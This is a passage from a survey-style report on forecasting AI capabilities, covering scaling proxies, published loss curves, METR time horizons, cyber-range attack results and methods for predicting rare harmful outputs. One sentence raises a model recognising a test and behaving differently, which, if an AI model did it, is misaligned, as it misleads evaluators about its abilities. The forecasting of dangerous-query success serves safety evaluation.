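where mₜ measures the model's agreement with the expert at token t and wₜ is the importance of that token. For example, m could be 1 if the expert's token was the model's top guess and 0 if not, with larger weights for rare tokens. If a model gets a common word with weight 0.1 right, then misses one rare word and gets another right, each with weight 0.9, the proxy is 1.0/1.9, or 0.53. Without the weights it would be 0.67.

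Combining ten measures with eight ways of weighting them gives 80 possible proxies. With so many, one will fit almost any past curve, so the researchers chose the proxy by fitting on part of the early data and testing on the rest. They predicted the scores of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at the end of pretraining by fitting curves to the first 80,000 steps and extending them to step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the proxy's typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on computation.

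Patel and colleagues say their proxy method is comparable even where another method did better, but the results vary more between tests than that suggests. The proxy had the smallest error on five of the ten tests. On ARC Easy it was wrong by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss curve, and on OpenBookQA it was wrong by 6.9 points, while the computation curve was almost exactly right. The proxy's main advantage is probably that it avoided the very large errors of the other methods, which reached 13 points.

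These forecasts come from a single run of one model on fairly easy tests. For six harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated only the proxy, not the score, over about a fourfold increase in computation. This leaves open whether a rising proxy can forecast a score that is still at chance, which is the case that matters most for emergence. In a separate experiment on those tests, a combination of proxies ranked 18 models from different families more accurately than loss did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.36. That result supports the earlier warning about using loss to compare models from different developers.

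In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast the progress of other networks during training. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, tested on 66 tasks. It predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities the model being trained gave to individual tokens of a held-out text. Its mean error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the curves used the true future loss. On model families outside the training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the logistic curves' error roughly quadrupled, while the network remained the most accurate method.

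About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that learns from past scores, and the other 10% came from the token probabilities. The network also gives a range for each forecast, which is useful because a developer deciding whether to stop and test needs to know how wrong the forecast might be. The 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow.

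The average error is low partly because some scores changed little. On MMLU, models this small mostly score near chance, so always guessing the average score from the training data would give an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. The training runs also include few examples of a frontier model learning something difficult, and all 66 tasks involve choosing an answer.

### Formulas that allow for bends

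A logistic curve can bend in only one way. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can bend several times and covers parameters, data, training steps, computation spent on answering and settings such as the learning rate together. With one input x and one bend, and without its upper and lower limits, it reduces to

y = b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

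where y is an error rate or loss. Well before the bend, the last factor is close to 1 and y falls as x^(−c₀). Well after it, y falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). The bend occurs where x^(c₁) equals d, and a smaller f makes it sharper.

In backtests, the full formula extrapolated more accurately than any of the simpler formulas on eight of nine language problems and about 61% of image classification problems. On the language problems, its typical error was between 0.4% and 2.2% of the value it was predicting. For an average of several common-sense tests, the error was 1.3%, compared with 4.5% for the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The formula also predicted the end of a plateau on an artificial puzzle in which a network must find the four relevant digits out of 40. Neither loss nor error improves visibly for the first few hundred training steps, but the formula correctly extrapolated the later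 improvement from earlier points.

Caballero and colleagues found a limit to this. To predict what lies beyond a bend, the forecaster needs data points sufficiently close to it. This follows from the equation. If c₁ = 1 and f = 0.25, the last factor lowers y by 1.5% when x is half its value at the bend, which careful measurement might detect, but by only 0.0025% when x is a tenth of that value. The data then contain practically no information about the bend, and any values of c₁ and d fit equally well. Their simulation showed the same limit, even without noise.

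Each point on the puzzle's curve was an average of more than 100 training runs, which made a faint bend visible. A developer who has trained one large model has only one point, and chance may have shifted it. Flexible formulas can therefore give earlier warning of a change that has begun, but not of one that has left no measurable trace in the smaller models.

### How far the trials reach

The table lists the main trials by the gap between the models or checkpoints used for fitting and those predicted. The errors do not all measure the same thing, so a smaller error does not necessarily mean a better method.

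| Source | What they predicted | Gap in computation | Error | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000-fold | Described as very small | Registered |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems | At least 1,000-fold | Described as small, except on the easiest problems | Registered |
| Owen | Individual BIG-bench tasks | 10-fold | 18 points | Backtest |
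| Snell and colleagues | Whether an ability has appeared | Up to 4-fold | Accurate in some cases | Backtest |
| Ruan and colleagues | GPT-4's performance as an agent | Not known | Described as precise | Backtest |
| Patel and colleagues | Ten multiple-choice tests later in a run | 18-fold | 2.4 points | Backtest |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks later in a run | Up to 5-fold | 2.0 points | Backtest |
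| Zhang and colleagues | Near-best scores of later models | None | 2.2 points, in the share of models under the curve | Backtest |

The errors of about two points on task scores come from forecasts within a single run, where model size and architecture stay the same. Owen's 18-point error is closer to what a developer faces when it moves to a larger model. OpenAI extrapolated much further in its GPT-4 forecasts, but it had designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales, and it chose problems that small models could sometimes solve.

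A safety team would want a forecast, recorded before training, of one named ability that existing models almost entirely lack, over at least a tenfold increase in computation. No trial in the table meets all of these conditions. Snell and colleagues come closest to forecasting an ability that existing models lack, while OpenAI comes closest on the increase in computation and on recording the forecast before training. Most of the trials also did not involve anything like a dangerous task, which usually takes many steps and has no list of answers to choose from.

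OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal. A public set of such forecasts, including failed ones, would be better evidence of how far to trust these methods than further backtests.

### Forecasts by people

People have also registered forecasts of test scores using judgement instead of a fitted curve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests). Among other things, they predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by mid-2025 on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU, and QuALITY (reading of long passages). They also predicted when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.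 The Institute reported in 2025 how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 44% | 20% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

Both groups underestimated progress on every question, the superforecasters by more. Unlikely things do happen. The four outcomes are also not independent, since faster progress in general would have raised them all, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Underestimating progress is worse for safety than overestimating it, because a developer who expects an ability too late will also prepare for it too late.

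The forecasters also had a harder problem than someone fitting a scaling curve. A curve gives the expected score for a given amount of computation, but the forecasters had to guess how much computation developers would use three years later and what training methods they would invent. One new method, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, greatly improved results in mathematics. A curve fitted to base models in 2022 would not have predicted this improvement either, even with the right figure for computation.

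## The record of frontier models: published loss figures, time horizons and sudden gains

Until late 2026, people outside the AI companies rarely saw the loss of each new frontier model, the figure forecasters would most like to have. OpenAI published a series of these figures in November and Anthropic followed in December. Together with older records of the models' abilities, they show how closely abilities have followed loss and how sudden some recent gains were.

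### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI measured its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards on a fixed, held-out sample of its own code. Pachocki reports the results as log-perplexity, another name for loss. The table lists his figures with the abilities he associates with them. The middle column is exp(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the actual next tokens.

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
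|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

The last row is a prediction that Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress, and he says he does not know what the abilities will be. A forecast this vague is very hard to get wrong, since any impressive new ability in a model at 0.69 would fit it.

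His best evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and results then came one after another. Earlier models had faced the same kind of problem, so the change was not simply due to a new test. But the post does not report how many problems each model attempted or solved. The newer model may also have had better post-training, or more time to work on each problem.

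In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the length of programming task that OpenAI's best model could complete with about a 50% success rate rose 90-fold, from 4 minutes to roughly 6 hours, according to figures in the newsletter Understanding AI. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

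Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He also concedes that loss does not correspond to any task people care about. The size of a given improvement is hard to judge because the floor on loss is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65.

Microsoft responded by testing its base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported a result of 0.819 and said it was in the same range as the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable as measures of how well each model predicts this code. They are weaker evidence that the models are equally capable, because the companies probably trained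 on different data.

For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose one tokenizer divides a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and another divides it into 200. A model that uses the first tokenizer and has a loss of 0.80 nats per token has the same total loss, 200 nats, as a model that uses the second and has a loss of 1.00 nats per token. Both score 0.29 bits per byte, but comparing their loss per token would make the second model look much worse.

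### A bend in the curve

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures within days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models, which amounts to

L(t) = a − b·t − d·max(0, t − t₀)

where t is the release date and t₀ is the date of the bend. Before t₀ the loss falls by b a year, and after it by b + d. The best fit put the bend in February 2026, with a fall of about 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The formula has four adjustable numbers for 13 points, and the steep part covers less than a year, so the later slope is much less certain than the earlier one.

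The bend might reflect a backlog of research. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the work, though he adds that AI has contributed to the design of the most recent models.

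The reason for the fall in loss matters for any forecast. If OpenAI was catching up on a backlog of delayed improvements, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used them up. If AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, the loss could keep falling at the same rate or faster.

Some of the bend could also come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the text into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and the loss per token rises. This would hide some of the progress made around 2024 and make the earlier slope too shallow. But a change in 2024 could not by itself make the loss fall faster from February 2026.

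The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample explains the bend. Since every model is tested on the same text, an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the results in the same direction. A change in the training data is a more plausible problem. If OpenAI began to train on more code that resembled its own, the loss on this sample would fall faster than the loss on other text.

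Anthropic's figures could help show whether the bend is specific to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### When the loss might reach 0.70

The two slopes give very different dates for the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. The table starts from a reported loss of 0.732.

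| Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.022 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |

The first entry, for example, is the remaining fall of 0.032 divided by 0.156, or about 0.2 years. If the recent improvement came partly from a backlog, the true date probably lies between the two.

Even a precise date for reaching a loss of 0.70 would not establish when a model will gain a particular ability. Nobody has published a curve relating this loss to success at any named task, and the flat loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows that tasks can become possible without a fall in loss. OpenAI might also reach 0.70 with a base model and need months of post-training before anyone could see what it can do. The threshold experiments in small models found turning points at particular losses, but only after the models had passed them, and only for models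 trained on the same data. For OpenAI's models, the equivalent would be a forecast registered now that a model at 0.70 will succeed at a stated rate on tasks where a model at 0.76 fails.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The other long record of frontier models measures tasks directly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a logistic curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the time that people needed. The curve has the form

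p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human working time and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish in minutes, or spend much longer.

The choice of success rate makes a large difference. With β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have these others:

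| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

These values are close to the real ones for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate and about 4 hours for 80%. After METR added the model to its graph in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the graph does not address reliability. He is right that the 50% measure is a poor guide to what a company could safely leave to a model. But a 50% success rate may be more than enough for dangerous tasks, because an attacker who fails can often try again.

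In the original series, time horizons doubled about every four months. Extrapolating the series assumes that the doubling will continue, but a logistic fit for one model contains no information about the next model.

### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

A model's 50% horizon depends mostly on the tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and there were few of these for recent models. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the decisive range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity or machine-learning tasks, areas that OpenAI says it targets in training its coding models. The essay argues that a horizon can grow because of effort in a few commercially valuable areas, which would make it weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work. It does not accuse developers of training to improve their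 place on the graph.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader's estimate of about 6 hours falls within that range, so the apparent doubling in two months could be partly noise.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its time-horizon estimates using a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold for the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case each trend would be correct for its own tasks.

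METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip releases because it has limited capacity, and that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. Missing releases can make a gain look more sudden than it was, just as missing sizes in a model family can.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. METR had to rely on estimates of how long they would take, partly because timing people on such tasks requires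 so much skilled work. Having three experts each complete twenty 100-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of work for one person.

Some of the new tasks call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects the models' uneven performance to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. A single time horizon would hide this unevenness, and there is no obvious way to combine results from tasks that a computer can mark with results from tasks that METR's staff must judge.

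### Success on the companies' own research

The strongest criticism of the time-horizon record comes from comparing it with real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents succeed at tasks inside the companies. He estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for the possibility that researchers gave the agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long as his figure for Google and 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI.

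Part of this gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take. Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times as fast, but fully adjusting for this would still leave a substantial gap of three- to fourfold. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

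By contrast, OpenAI's own summary in *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The table uses METR's formula to convert these figures into time horizons, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints.

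| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

These are rough estimates, because each month's curve is drawn through only two points, and the 80% values are well below the length of the shortest task in the calculation. But they suggest how both accounts can be right. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

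Real work is also a less controlled test than a benchmark. As agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder tasks, so success rates could stay flat even though the agents are getting better. The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A shift towards monitoring would raise the overall rate with no change in ability. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason to distrust predictions of what AI will do in ordinary research, but weaker evidence about how quickly the underlying ability is growing.

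### Two sudden gains

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small, unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve but AI models at first could not. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, on comparable terms. The March result alone gave no basis for expecting either later score.

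By July, however, there was a trend. On the log-odds scale used for logistic forecasts, the scores are −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5, a rise of about 1.1 a month until July and 1.0 a month after that. A forecaster who extended the line from the first two scores would have predicted about 66% for September, or about 56% using the release date of Claude Opus 4.6 in February instead of the test's release date in March. The actual score lies between the two. This backtest is weak evidence that the method works, because it uses three points from two companies and the formula was chosen after the results were known. But it does show that a gain can be unpredictable from near-zero scores and become fairly predictable a few months later.

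Scores also depended on the testing software. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that let it use OpenAI's own methods of managing long contexts. This 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September, and it involved no change to the model.

The other case is closer to the dangers that worry safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts.

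The average rose by six steps, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten runs. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed in total. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the increase therefore came from the complete runs, which would have been hard to predict from progress on the partial ones.

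The average number of steps completed still gave better warning than the number of complete attacks. If the steps had to be done in order and were all equally hard, Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 would imply a success rate of about 95% on each step, and so about a 19% chance (0.95³²) of completing all 32. A tester making that assumption would already have expected some complete attacks from it. The same calculation gives Mythos Preview about a 46% chance. It completed three of ten attempts, but that is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so it doesn't show that the formula is wrong. The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. If one or two of them stop most attempts, a forecaster needs to know which ones, and whether the next model can get past them.

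### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR also studied whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated, this time with access to internal data. It published the results in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study covered internal test scores, training data and computation, and included about 15 interviews with staff. It took 11 weeks, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

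The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

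Readers cannot fully check that last estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its general conclusions and describe much of what was missing, which makes the report more useful than a statement from the company alone. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on what caused the acceleration, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

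The part outsiders can see also fits other explanations. Ord suggests that Mythos, which came from a much larger training run, brought a one-off jump in ability, and that progress was otherwise about 1.4 times as fast as before. Another LessWrong contributor, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data well.

These readings may fit the past equally well and still lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 28.5 in one year. If the whole increase came from a lasting 1.9-fold acceleration, the index will gain 85.5 points over three years, counting that year as the first. If the rate rose only 1.4-fold, to 21 points a year, and a single jump supplied the other 7.5, it will gain 70.5. Results from more models would distinguish the two, but a developer who needs to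 prepare now doesn't have them.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at about the new rate. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, perhaps simply because it reached the stage of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. METR's explanation also fits the timing, since Rodriguez notes that by October 2025 Claude could write code on its own for hours. Future progress should help to decide between the two, because Anthropic's rate should level off as OpenAI's did if nostalgebraist is right, whereas growing help from AI could keep pushing it up if METR is.

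Rodriguez reports a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic left in. This fairly answers the suggestion that METR misread a graph, but it gives no one outside METR and Anthropic a way to test the alternative explanations.

### What changes from one release to the next

A new frontier model usually has more parameters or more training computation than the last one, but it also has different data, different post-training and often more computation to use when it answers. Comparing successive releases therefore shows only the combined effect of these changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, encountered this problem when it examined the acceleration of 2024. It notes that developers began to use more computation for answers, applied more reinforcement learning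 and introduced reasoning models within the same few months, so we can't tell from the dates which change mattered most.

One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on other tests comes from training with tools and many attempts, and a safety evaluation that allows neither would miss it.

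Published loss figures separate the effects of pretraining from those of everything that follows. They show that OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 owed little to better prediction of the company's own code. But they do not show how much of those gains came from post-training and how much from computation at use, or whether a fall in loss came from a larger model, more text or a different mixture of data. To find out, a developer would have to change one thing at a time, as in the controlled experiments, and it has no commercial reason to train a frontier model that way.

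Spending on answers is easier to control, because a tester can run the same model with different budgets. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model reaches when it may spend freely from the cost of reaching a fixed score. Suppose an old model succeeds on 60% of tasks at $100 per task, and a new one succeeds on 60% at $10 and 75% at $100. The new model scores 15 points higher at the old budget and reaches the old score at 90% lower cost. If the tester compares the old model at $10 with the new one at $100, the gain will look larger than it would if both models had the same budget. METR adds that a score at unlimited spending has no clear meaning if success never levels off as the budget grows.

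## Experiments on the tests themselves: how much ability an evaluation misses

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 in one day show how much a result can depend on the test as well as the model. This is most troubling when a model scores zero. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have had too few attempts, a poor prompt or no access to useful tools, or it may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

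### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a model fails at a task 100 times in a row. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3%. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is under 3%, but they cannot say that it is zero. After n failures and no successes, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Whether such a bound is reassuring depends on how many attempts people will make once they have the model. With a success rate of 0.1%, a run of 100 attempts will usually contain no success at all, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The last column of the table assumes that the true rate is as high as the bound allows.

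| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. They matter most when a failed attempt has little consequence. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try thousands of times and check each result, whereas a failed attack on a live network may alert the people defending it.

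Attempting every task thousands of times would be expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* introduced a method called PassUntil to find trends that appear only as zeros on ordinary tests. The pass rates described earlier, of well under 1% on a hard programming problem, came from this method.

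1. Give the model the same question repeatedly and check each answer by computer.
2. Stop when r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2, or after about 100,000 attempts.
3. Estimate the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts made.
4. Do this for models of several sizes, fit a curve for each question, extend the curves to a larger model and average the results.

The curve is

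P(N) = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. It resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates, with parameters in place of computation, and it holds if the loss on every token of the answer shrinks towards zero as N^(−α). When small models never solve a question, the researchers use the loss on the correct answer instead, and convert it to a success rate using the relationship they found on easier questions.

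The researchers trained one series of models on code alone and another on code mixed with general text. They fitted the curves to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Test | Training data | Actual success rate | Predicted | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
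| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixed | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's abstract reports only the best of the four errors, 0.05%. On Emoji Movie, a single curve for the whole test did better than separate curves for each question, with an error of 9%. The extrapolation was also short, because the researchers increased the training data in proportion to the parameters and the largest model took only about 2.6 times as much computation to train as the one before it. The method is more impressive for detecting progress at success rates below 1% than for predicting far ahead.

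Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upwards. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate, 1/K, averages about 4.7%. The bias is proportionally larger at lower rates, so it can make improvement between small models look slower than it is. Stopping after more successes would reduce the bias but require more attempts.

More attempts did not make every ability predictable. The researchers also tested eight tasks whose prompt examples follow deliberately odd patterns. On five of them, success rates rose faster with model size than the curve allows, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, so the early part of the trend was missing.

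A common explanation for sudden gains is that a task has several steps. The researchers prove that if success on each step follows the curve above, success on the whole task improves more slowly than that curve as models grow, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, and that a faster-improving one eventually overtakes the others. A curve with two mechanisms fitted their data better, but it also has more adjustable constants. Each task had only 20 questions, and nobody looked inside the models for the mechanisms. If their explanation is right, extending an early trend will underestimate later progress even with perfect measurements.

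### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

PassUntil follows an ability across models, whereas Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, keep the model fixed and predict what will happen when it receives far more queries than the testers tried. A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and release it to people who send billions. Their method relies on the fact that a query that didn't produce the behaviour in the test still had some probability of producing it.

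1. Collect a sample of queries of the kind the developer expects after release.
2. Estimate the probability p that each one produces the harmful output, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a specified answer directly.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.
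5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The line implies that the most effective query in a set of n has a probability of about

Q(n) = exp(−k·n^(−γ))

where k and γ are positive constants. This has the same form as the PassUntil curve, with queries in place of parameters. Suppose the most effective query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the most effective in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase, the most effective query in 10,000 has a 0.2% chance and the most effective in 100,000 has a 1.7% chance.

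Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries written by another AI model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error across all settings was about fiftyfold on a logarithmic scale, so some misses must have been very large.

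Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but only roughly indicates whether the model would give useful help. A smaller experiment used sampled answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Forecasts of whether any query would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries works,

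1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which gives the 63% above when n is 1,000 and every p is 0.1%. This total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work.

The main weakness is that Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The method can therefore show how risk grows with the volume of familiar queries, but it may miss a new kind of query that works much better. The method also shows that a harmful output can first appear after release with no change in the model, and an observer could mistake this for a new ability.

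### What prompting, tools and fine-tuning add

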